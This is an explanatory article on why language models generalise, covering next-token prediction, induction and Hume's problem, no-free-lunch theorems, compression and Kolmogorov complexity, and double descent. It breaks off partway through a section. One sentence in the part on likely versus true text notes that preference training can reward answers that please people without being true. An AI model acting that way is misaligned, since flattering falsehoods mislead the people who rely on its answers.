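# How language models generalise from training data, and why their inferences are probable and not certain

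## How a language model is trained, and why learning from examples yields probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Zhong's lecture slides, *Pretraining Large Language Models*, define it as "a probabilistic model that predicts the next token in a sequence". Developers build it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and regularly answer questions and solve problems that their training text does not contain.

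Researchers say a language model generalises when it performs well on inputs from outside its training data. This requires reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, a kind of inference that philosophers studied long before computers existed. No number of examples makes such an inference certain, so a model's answers have some probability of error even when training has gone well.

### Predicting the next token

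A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and predicts as a unit. Given the unfinished sentence "The cat slept on the", a model might give "sofa" a probability of 0.50, "bed" 0.30, "roof" 0.15 and "moon" 0.05 (these numbers are invented). These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A real model spreads its probabilities over its whole vocabulary, which may hold 50,000 tokens or more.

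Training compares the distribution with what the writer wrote. If the text continues with "bed", the loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of 0.30, or about 1.20. A model that gave "bed" a probability of 0.90 would have a loss of only 0.11. If the text continues with "moon" instead, the first model's loss is 3.00. The average of these values over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) put a typical training loss at around 2 per token, compared with about 11 for uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of roughly one in seven for the token that came next.

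An algorithm called gradient descent lowers the loss. For each parameter, it computes how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Wollowski (2024) explains in *Large Language Models* that developers average the errors over a batch of examples before each adjustment because steps based on single examples would make the parameters fluctuate. Developers don't write rules about cats or beds. The parameters that produce the prediction after "The cat slept on the" also produce the predictions for every other sentence, so each step changes the model's behaviour even on text outside its training data. A theory of generalisation has to explain why these changes so often improve the model's predictions on that text.

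Developers call this first stage pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models, describes two stages that follow it, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant or a reasoner. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but on worked examples of the answers its developers want. Preference tuning shifts probability towards the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Not every model goes through these stages in this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models, including Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers apply reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and a version of Olmo 3 that goes from pretraining to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning.

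### Turning probabilities into text

To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how even the probabilities are. If z(w) is the model's raw score for token w, the probability of w at temperature T is exp(z(w)/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. At temperature 1, the cat sentence keeps the probabilities above. At 0.5, "sofa" rises to 0.68 and "moon" falls to 0.01. At 2, "sofa" falls to 0.38 and "moon" rises to 0.12.

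The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides compare three ways of continuing "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with the capital of France. Sampling from the full distribution yields "accordion Tuesday gravel", because the tiny probabilities of thousands of absurd tokens in the vocabulary add up. Nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up, for example, 90% of the probability, gives a remark about the city's architecture. An unlucky draw also affects the text that follows, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for later ones. With sampling, the same model can answer the same question differently without any change in its parameters.

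### Deduction, induction and Hume's problem

In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion. If all squares have four sides and this figure is a square, then it has four sides. An inductive argument draws a conclusion about unobserved cases from observed ones, and true premises make that conclusion probable at best. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) classifies the predictions of language models as inductive because training infers the model itself from particular pieces of text. This includes predictions about arithmetic. We can deduce that 17 times 24 is 408, but a model that immediately replies "408" relies on parameters fitted to examples, and fitting them does not guarantee a correct reply.

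The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, part of a book from 1748, that no reasoning justifies trusting such inferences. People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread has done so before, which assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot prove this assumption, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change and, for example, the sun will not rise tomorrow. Experience cannot prove it either, because arguing that the future will resemble the past since it always has relies on the same assumption, which Hume called "going in a circle".

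Hume attributed such inferences to custom and did not advise anyone to stop making them. Scholars still disagree about how sceptical he meant his argument to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, some read it as a psychological claim that people do not reach their expectations by reasoning, which leaves open whether those expectations are justified in some other way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as automated induction and concludes that its success has not solved the philosophical problem. Citing that success as a reason to trust future inferences is circular, because it assumes that future cases will resemble past ones.

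### Ten successes in ten trials

Hume also asked why a hundred uniform cases should support a conclusion that a single case does not. Probability theory can answer this, at the price of an assumption. Suppose that a trial has some fixed but unknown chance θ of success, that the trials are independent, and that before any trial every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally credible. This last assumption is a uniform prior. Ten successes in a row have probability θ¹⁰, so values of θ near 1 gain credibility and values near 0 lose it. The probability of an eleventh success is the average of θ under these new weights:

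∫θ¹¹dθ / ∫θ¹⁰dθ = (1/12) / (1/11) = 11/12 ≈ 0.92.

In general, after s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814. After a hundred successes in a hundred trials, the probability is 101/102, or about 0.99. Further successes bring it closer to 1, but it never reaches 1 after any finite number of trials.

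The figure of 11/12 depends on both the prior and the ten successes. Suppose someone spreads belief evenly over all 2,048 possible sequences of eleven results instead of over the values of θ. Only two of those sequences begin with ten successes, and one of them ends in failure, so the probability of success on the eleventh trial is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 after any other ten results. Both priors look neutral, but only the one over θ allows learning from experience.

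The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a more general rule for trials with t possible outcomes: an outcome that has occurred s times in n trials gets the probability (s + k)/(n + kt), where k is a positive number that someone has to choose. For ten successes in ten trials with two possible outcomes, k = 1 gives Laplace's 11/12, k = 10 gives 2/3 and k = 0.1 gives 0.99. If the rule is applied to text with 50,000 possible tokens and k = 1, a word that has followed a phrase ten times out of ten has a probability of only 11/50,010, or about 0.0002, of following it again. A learner with this prior would need an enormous number of repetitions of every phrase before it could predict anything with confidence, and most sentences in a new document have never occurred before. Language models predict far better than this, so they must use evidence from one phrase to predict what follows another,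 which requires some assumption about which phrases are alike.

We also assume that the trials are independent. Counting past outcomes does not help predict the next one if the process that produces them is about to change. Bertrand Russell's example was a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and one day wrings its neck.

### Many rules fit the same data

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown rule that assigns to each whole number from 0 to 18 a number from the same range. The rule sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict its output for 0. Sixteen inputs remain open and each has nineteen possible outputs, so 19¹⁶ rules, about 288 quintillion, agree with the data. These rules are split equally among the nineteen possible outputs for 0.

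A rule that returns its input fits the three observations and gives 0, which is the answer most people would guess. The remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 fits them just as well and gives 9. The cubic rule comes from a larger family of formulas, which might count against it because a large family can fit anything, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it also belongs to a small one. There are 361 straight-line formulas, and also 361 cubic formulas that begin with x³ − 4x². These cubic formulas look contrived to a human reader, but the three observations give no reason to think they are.

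In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the name "bias" to "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). Researchers now usually call this inductive bias. The term doesn't imply prejudice, and it covers preferences such as those for straight lines or short formulas.

David Wolpert formalised the need for such a bias in a set of theorems in the 1990s. According to the no-free-lunch theorem for learning from labelled examples, no learner beats another on unseen cases when results are averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. Any method of predicting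 each morning from the mornings before makes no mistakes in exactly one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one. Its average error rate is therefore one half, whether it expects the past to continue or always expects the reverse.

Wolpert concluded that, before any assumption about the world, all learning algorithms are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald dispute this. They argue that weighting all histories equally assumes a world in which nothing can be learned, much like the prior that kept the eleventh trial at 1/2, and that Wolpert gives no good reason for that weighting. They do accept that for every learner that goes straight from data to conclusions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. This weaker claim needs no averaging, and it is enough to show that each such learner needs a bias and that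 no bias suits every situation. In the later *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert expresses a learner's performance as an inner product, which in effect measures how well the learner matches the distribution of problems it meets. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) likewise makes the theorem's practical relevance depend on how well real problems align with the learner's bias.

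Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take their bias as an explicit input, a family of candidate rules, and that one can justify such a method relative to the family it is given. This is useful to a statistician who has reasons for choosing a particular family, but less useful for a general-purpose language model, whose developers choose a network design and a training method without stating which regularities they expect in text.

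Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience cannot supply the first bias either, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem, to which the same counting applies. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day the environment presents a number and kills every creature that fails to return it. Suppose the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every possible rule in equal proportion, only one in nineteen survivors passes a test with a new number on the fourth day, the same rate as blind guessing. Selection produces generalisation only if the original population contained a disproportionate share of suitable rules. They suggest that this was the case in nature, because molecules form simple computing mechanisms more readily than complicated ones.

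### Where a model's uncertainty comes from

Finzi and colleagues split a model's test loss, its average loss on fresh text from the same source as the training text, into three parts:

test loss = irreducible error + approximation gap + generalisation gap.

The irreducible error is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain for someone who knew the true process behind it. If cats really slept on sofas, beds, roofs and moons in the proportions given earlier, a perfect predictor would still have an average loss of 1.14 at that point in the sentence. The approximation gap is how far the loss on the training text exceeds the irreducible error, whether because the network is too small or because training did not find the best settings. The generalisation gap is the loss on new text minus the loss on the training text.

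For language models trained on only a few passes over their data, the generalisation gap is extremely small compared with the other two parts. This is surprising because, as Finzi and colleagues note, modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Classical theory predicts a small gap when the family of candidate rules is small, and these networks do not obviously form such a family. However, the finding applies only to an average over tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any disputed fact, and only to text of the same kind as the training text.

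A single answer can be uncertain for several separate reasons:

- The text itself may be unpredictable. Nobody can know which name a novelist will give to the next character.
- The fact may be missing from the training data, which are finite. A private person's birthday may never have appeared there.
- The model may fit the pattern poorly. It may have seen thousands of long multiplications and still not compute them reliably.
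- Several rules may fit the data equally well and disagree about the new case, as the two rules for the number 0 do.
- Sampling adds chance of its own. A model that gives the right token 0.9 will produce a wrong one in a tenth of draws at temperature 1. Greedy decoding removes this source and none of the others.

More data helps with missing facts and may eliminate some of the competing rules, while a larger network or longer training can improve a poor fit. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a prompt can leave the output uncertain. The prompt may lack context that someone could supply, such as a document or a clarification of the request, or it may be ambiguous in a way that no further information would resolve, as in a request for a good poem, which has no single correct output. Majumdar proves that the share of the uncertainty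 the prompt resolves sets a ceiling that no model of any size can exceed. In a comparison of published test results, top scores in mathematics had levelled off near the maximum, while most top scores in writing had levelled off well below it. This fits the theory, although imperfect grading of the writing could produce the same pattern.

### Likely text and true statements

A next-token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, and it can be higher or lower than the probability that a statement is true. After "People use only ten percent of their", the word "brain" is very likely because people often repeat this false claim. A model may give "Paris", "The capital is Paris" and "It's Paris" a low probability each, only because the probability of one correct answer is split among them. Majumdar similarly argues that many different strings of tokens meet the same specification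 for computer code, so uncertainty about the string need not be uncertainty about whether the program works.

Once developers have rewarded certain answers in post-training, the model's probabilities no longer estimate how often a continuation would follow in ordinary writing. Post-training may make them track truth more closely, but training on human preferences can also reward answers that please people without being true. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often its statements prove true.

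Language models nevertheless succeed on new inputs far more often than a learner without a suitable bias could. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the field by Gan, Ren and colleagues, calls the theoretical understanding of these models "disproportionately nascent". *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) likens the bias to a soft prior, which favours some rules without excluding the rest. It cites a 2024 experiment in which every artificially distorted version of English was harder for language models to learn than English itself. Ebtekar and colleagues propose that the bias favours rules that a short program can express. Other researchers look for an explanation in the training algorithm, the statistics of text or the process that produced the text, and they do not agree on which bias lets the models succeed on new inputs.

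## The view that models generalise because they compress their training text

The missing bias may be a preference for short descriptions. Compressing a file means rewriting it in fewer bits. This works only if the file contains regularities, and the regularities that save the most space are often those that produced the file. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) illustrates this with a file of a million worked examples of arithmetic. The best way to compress it is probably to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could also answer sums that aren't in the file. Chiang doubts that language models have done anything like this, but others think this kind of compression is roughly why they generalise.

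Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, defended the idea in a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. Suppose a very good program compresses two files together, a large one of general text and a small one of examples of some task. It can use patterns from the first file to shorten the second, so the joint file takes less space than the two compressed separately. The space saved measures the structure the files share. On this account, pretraining on web text helps with a later task to the extent that the two have structure in common. A good learner can be guaranteed only to use whatever help the first file contains. If that file is random noise, it contains none, and compressing the two together saves no space.

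### How a prediction becomes a code

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns any next-token distribution into a lossless code, from which a decoder can rebuild the exact text. In the earlier example, "The cat slept on the", "sofa" had a probability of 0.50 and "bed" 0.30. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities, so "sofa" gets the part from 0 to 0.50 and "bed" the part from 0.50 to 0.80. If the next word is "bed", the encoder keeps the interval from 0.50 to 0.80 and runs the model on the longer text. If the model now gives "all" a probability of 0.50, "until" 0.25 and "and" 0.25, the encoder divides the remaining interval in those proportions. If the next word is "until", it keeps the part from 0.65 to 0.725.

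The encoder then specifies this interval in binary digits, each of which halves the range. A first digit of 1 selects the upper half of the interval from 0 to 1, a 0 after it selects the lower half of that, and so on. The digits 10101 select the range from 0.65625 to 0.6875, which lies entirely inside the final interval, so these five bits encode both words. The decoder has a copy of the same model and can repeat the first division. The encoded number lies between 0.50 and 0.80, so the first word is "bed". Dividing that interval again gives the second word, "until".

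The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities, here 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, and specifying an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, each token adds its own cost of −log₂ p. A token with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit and one with probability 0.01 costs about 6.6 bits. "Bed" costs 1.74 bits and "until" costs 2, which makes 3.74, and rounding up to whole digits accounts for the rest of the five. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) show that, with exact arithmetic, the excess stays below two bits for the whole message, however long it is. For a text of n tokens, therefore,

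code length ≈ −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

The code length equals the summed training loss, apart from the base of the logarithm. Dividing a loss in natural logarithms by 0.693 converts it to bits, so a typical loss of 2 per token is about 2.9 bits. When gradient descent lowers the loss, it also shortens the code, even if no one uses the model to compress a file.

A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If adding a symbol to a text lengthens its compressed version by b bits, one can assign that symbol a probability proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and used it to continue a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords. It produced mostly meaningless strings of letters, whereas the language model Chinchilla wrote fluent sentences about peers.

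### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that prints the text and then stops. Unlike arithmetic coding, it doesn't require a model to supply probabilities. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. Most strings have no program much shorter than they are, because there are far fewer short programs than longer strings. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. No compressor can shorten every file, for much the same reason that no learner does well in every possible world.

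In 1964, Ray Solomonoff used program length to build a general theory of prediction. Consider every program that predicts text, and give each one a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight. As text arrives, each program's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to that text, and the overall prediction is the weighted average. If some program q predicts the text well, Solomonoff's average can do only slightly worse:

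−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + L(q).

Here S(x) is the probability that the average gives to the text x, and L(q) is the length of q. If q is 1,000 bits long, the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor over the entire text is at most 1,000 bits higher than q's. For a text of a million tokens, that is at most 0.001 bits per token.

Giving more weight to rules with shorter programs supplies a bias that experience alone cannot. Of the rules that fitted the numbers 4, 8 and 11, the one that returns its input has a shorter program than the cubic in most programming languages, so it receives more weight. A language designed with a single command for the cubic would reverse that preference. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little for a large body of text but can determine which rule receives more weight after three observations.

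No computer can carry out either calculation exactly. Finding the shortest program for a text would require running every shorter candidate, and some of those never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop. A computer can find a short program that prints the text, but it generally cannot prove that a shorter program that is still running will never print it. Solomonoff's average has the same problem because it covers the same infinite collection of programs.

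Sutskever suggested that neural networks approximate this ideal. A network with many layers can run small programs, and gradient descent searches through them by adjusting parameters, so training amounts to a miniature Kolmogorov compressor. This is an analogy and not a theorem, since gradient descent neither lists programs nor measures their length. According to *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, a forum post about the talk, an audience member objected that the order of the data affects a network's training but not Kolmogorov complexity.

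### Counting the size of the model

Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested language models as compressors in 2023. They used one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, split into pieces of 2,048 bytes. The largest model they tested, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on text. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and audio, and LZMA2 is similar to gzip but stronger.

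| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. By either set of figures, Chinchilla compressed images and speech better than the specialised formats did, though it had almost certainly never been trained on such data. The small network more than doubled the size of the same files. Delétang and colleagues attribute the difference to in-context learning: the large model learns the statistics of an image or a recording from the first part of each piece and uses them to predict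 the rest. Random data, which have no patterns to learn, became slightly larger.

The ranking changes in the last column, which includes the size of the model because a decoder needs the model as well as the code. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the total is 140 times the size of the original text. If Chinchilla's compression rate held up on more text of the same kind, it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes before its total was smaller than LZMA2's. For any given amount of data, there is a model size beyond which extra parameters add more bytes to the model than they remove from the code.

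Counting every parameter towards the size of the compressed file may be too strict, however. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes a scheme in which the encoder and decoder start with the same untrained network. The encoder codes a batch of text using the network's current predictions, then trains the network on that batch. The decoder recovers the batch and repeats the training step, so it has the same network for the next batch. The compressed file contains the training code and the coded text, but no parameters. Its length is essentially the sum of the losses on each batch before the network trained on it. If each passage occurs only once, these are all losses on new text, so the file is short only if the network generalises early and well. The decoder does, however, have to repeat the whole training run.

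### What a network discards

All the codes so far are lossless. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, study lossy compression, which permanently discards some information, and they look for it inside the network. At each layer, a model turns a token and its context into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Conklin and colleagues measure how much this representation Z reveals about the preceding text X and about the following text Y. The unit is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In a theory called the information bottleneck, the ideal representation minimises

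I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z),

where β sets how much a bit about the following text is worth. Such a representation keeps whatever in the input helps with prediction and drops everything else.

Measuring this in a large model requires an approximation. The researchers scale every representation to the same length, so that only its direction matters, and place 100 random reference points on the resulting sphere. They divide each representation among these points, giving nearer points larger shares. Averaging the shares over many tokens gives a distribution whose entropy measures how widely the representations spread. Repeating the calculation for one input token at a time shows how much of that spread remains once the token is known, and the difference between the two entropies is the mutual information. The researchers use 10,000 samples of web text and condition on at most four tokens, because longer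 sequences recur too rarely.

Saved versions of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, show two phases of pretraining. At first, the model's representations gained information about the following text. Then, as the loss levelled off, they lost information about the input and moved towards the optimal trade-off. The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the optimum, and SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, also failed to approach it. SmolLM2 is competitive for its size, so a model can evidently predict text fairly well without much compression of this kind.

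Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 open models on six benchmarks. They divided each model's information about the following text by its information about the input, a ratio that approaches 1 at the optimum. This ratio correlated with average benchmark scores (r = 0.52). Information about the following text alone did not predict scores (r = 0.08), so the better models differed in keeping less other information about the input. The ratio predicted results in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in following instructions (r = 0.07). Average scores correlated more strongly with how well the representations separated answers that people preferred from answers they rejected (r = 0.76).

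These results fit the compression view, but they do not show that compression causes generalisation, because better data or longer training could improve both the ratio and the scores. The researchers also could not compute the true limit for large vocabularies, so they used a straight line as the "optimum" instead. They cite earlier work on small networks, which found that the second phase can depend on the type of unit in the network and that generalisation does not always require this phase.

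### Structure for a learner with limited computing power

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which matters a great deal to any real learner. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output looks like noise to anyone without its starting value. Its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, yet a language model trained on it would learn almost nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore consider only programs that finish within a time limit T. From these they select the program P* that minimises

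length of P + expected number of bits needed to code the data with P.

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that a learner with this much computing time can extract. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, meaning what still looks random to that learner. Pseudorandom output has almost no epiplexity and nearly maximal time-bounded entropy, while a repeated "01" has little of either. Epiplexity can be roughly estimated as the area between a network's training curve and its final loss. This area is large when the network keeps improving on the data and small when the data are trivial or impossible for it to learn.

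Finzi and colleagues use the concept to resolve three apparent paradoxes. One is that a fixed procedure cannot add information to its input, according to classical information theory, yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with little more than the rules of the game and ended up with megabytes of useful parameters. To study this, they trained networks to predict the result of applying one of three simple rules 48 times to a row of 64 black or white cells. The networks learned rule 15 quickly, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as they learned more of its partly regular patterns. The three rules are equally short, but only rule 54 produced much structure for the networks to learn.

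The second paradox concerns the order of the data, as in the objection to Sutskever's talk. By the classical measures, a chess game contains the same information whether the moves or the final position comes first. Networks trained with the final position first had a higher loss, because working back to the moves is harder, but also a higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, they matched the others at chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. Choosing networks by their original training loss would therefore have favoured the ones that did worse on the second task.

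The third is that a model that learns to predict data can at best reproduce the process that generated them. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and invent the clues afterwards, but predicting the culprit's name from the clues requires detective work. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of this with sequences of eight symbols. A table gave the probability of each symbol given the one before it, and the networks saw only part of the table. The best predictor uses the visible part and estimates the hidden part from the sequence so far. The trained networks reached a loss that is possible only by doing both, although the program that generated the sequences never estimates anything.

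For a given text, the best description is still the one with the shortest total length. But when choosing between texts to train on, Finzi and colleagues favour the one whose best description contains the longer program, because a model may reuse parts of that program elsewhere. In their comparison, web text had more epiplexity than chess games or small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. The higher epiplexity of web text may help explain why training on text transfers so widely, but they stress that epiplexity measures only the amount of structure and does not guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task.

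### The blurry JPEG

Chiang's essay starts with a photocopier that labelled three rooms on a floor plan as 14.13 square metres, although their areas differed. To save space, it had stored a single copy of labels that looked alike. Chiang compares ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, a compressed image that has lost its fine detail. Readers don't notice the blur because the model fills the gaps with fluent prose. Its false statements are like the photocopier's labels, readable but wrong. On this view, paraphrasing makes a model look as if it understood material it has stored only imprecisely. Chiang's evidence was GPT-3, a model from 2020, which usually got two-digit sums right but got only about 10% of five-digit sums right. Its training text included explanations of how to carry the 1, but it apparently still failed to do so.

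Computational Complexity's blog post *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) replies that Chiang has the wrong kind of compression in mind. A JPEG is meant to reproduce one particular picture, but a language model only needs to produce one of the many possible Wikipedia articles that would explain a topic equally well. It can keep a description of the whole set and discard the information about which article someone wrote, much as a manufacturer removes the water from orange juice and the customer later adds different water.

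Losslessly storing a million sums of two random five-digit numbers takes about 4.1 megabytes, even if a calculator program supplies the answers, because the numbers being added must still be stored. Lossy compression could discard those numbers and keep only the calculator, which takes up very little space and solves every other sum too. Conklin makes a similar point in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*: a lossless format memorises, whereas a lossy one has to group similar things together. GPT-3's arithmetic mistakes show that it had not found the rule for addition, but they do not show that lossy compression cannot find rules.

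The reply does not work for facts that don't follow from a rule. A stranger's birthday takes about 8.5 bits to specify, and knowing other people's birthdays doesn't reduce that number. A model that discards those bits but keeps the general pattern of biographies will still produce a date, usually the wrong one. Chiang's comparison with the photocopier fits such cases well.

Chiang also proposed a test of the analogy, saying it would no longer apply once models produced text good enough to train new models on. Developers now do train models on synthetic text, and Finzi and colleagues cite several studies in which this improved the models' abilities. In the 2025 copyright case Bartz v. Anthropic, the authors' side argued that a model compresses the expressive content of books and merely repeats it. Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, calls the compression argument "technically accurate but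 thoroughly misleading". How much of a particular book a model retains has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from describing the model as compression.

### Explanation or restatement

Code length and loss are the same quantity, so it is circular to say that a model predicts new text well because it compresses new text well. An explanation has to connect a short description of the training text to a low loss on other text. The description must include the model as well as the code, because a program that contains the whole training text can reproduce it without any further code, but is as long as the text and useless for predicting anything else. If the model and the code together are much shorter than the text, the model must have captured some regularity in it. Solomonoff's inequality and generalisation bounds based on a model's compressed size are two ways to make the connection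 precise.

Neither explains why human writing should have a short description that a network can represent, or why gradient descent should find it among the many parameter settings that fit the training text. Both show only what follows if such a description exists and the learner finds it or gives it enough weight. A short code also does not determine which regularities a model has learned. Gzip compresses Wikipedia to a third of its size by replacing repeated strings with shorter references, but it cannot write a sentence. Finzi and colleagues add that two models trained on different texts can reach the same loss and still differ greatly in how well they handle new tasks.

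The computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho reached a similar conclusion in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, a response to Chiang. Cho accepts that JPEG and language models are both forms of lossy compression. Each gives some probability to pictures or texts that were not in the original collection, and Cho argues that this mismatch is generalisation. It is usually a defect in a JPEG, but in a language model it often produces good new text. Cho considers the main question to be which parts of language-model training cause this difference.

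## The view that training favours simple solutions

Nobody tells a network to look for short descriptions, so if compression explains generalisation, something in the network's design or training must favour them. A 2016 experiment made this clear by showing that networks that generalise well can also memorise random labels.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. One network, with 1.6 million parameters, fitted all 50,000 training labels both times. It classified 86% of new photographs correctly after training on the true labels, but only 10%, the rate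 expected from guessing, after training on the random ones. A larger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels drawn from a thousand classes.

In classical learning theory, a small family of candidate rules generalises well because every rule in it probably has a training error close to its error on new data. A family that can fit any labels offers no such assurance. Counting only the rules that gradient descent can reach does not restore that assurance. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, if those rules were only a small part of the family, the random labels would have produced a high training error, and they did not.

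The usual precautions against overfitting don't explain the result either. Penalising large parameters and training on randomly cropped copies of the photographs raised the network's accuracy only from 86% to 89%. Since the network and the algorithm were the same for true and random labels, an explanation has to identify what makes real data suit them.

### Double descent

As a model grows, its error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Textbooks used to teach only the first fall and the rise, which they attributed to large models fitting noise. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to the second fall, which occurs beyond the size at which a model can just fit its training data perfectly, and which sometimes takes the error below its earlier minimum. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces double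 descent back to at least 1989 and reproduces it with a simple linear model, so it is not peculiar to modern networks.

Linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of features, show how this works. If a model has as many weights as there are data points, usually only one setting of the weights fits all the data. That setting must also fit the noise, often with large weights of opposite sign, and its predictions for new cases vary wildly. With more weights than data points, infinitely many settings fit, and the training method determines which one the model learns.

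Suppose a linear model is trained on a single data point with two features, both equal to 1, and a target of 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit it, such as 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step and stops at 0.5 and 0.5. Of all the pairs of weights that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights. If the features are noisy measurements of the target, this solution averages them and part of the noise cancels out. Each additional feature adds another measurement to the average, so the error can fall as the model grows.

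Most language models do not fit their training data perfectly. With one parameter for every 20 training tokens and a training loss of about 2, they have not memorised their data as the image classifiers did. They could still represent a vast number of rules that fit the training text about equally well, so something besides fit must determine which rules they learn.

### A preference that excludes nothing

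Wilson's explanation is a soft inductive bias: a learner can represent almost any function but favours some over others. The running example is a polynomial with many terms, trained to minimise

error on the data + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ²,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, the squared coefficient of x counts twice and that of x¹⁰ counts 1,024 times. Data that lie on a straight line therefore produce a straight line, even if the polynomial has 150 terms. If the data are pure noise, the same polynomial uses its higher terms and fits them perfectly, much as the image classifiers did with random labels. Wilson compared a quadratic, an ordinary polynomial of order 15 and one of order 15 with this penalty on three problems of varying difficulty. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the others at every size of training set.

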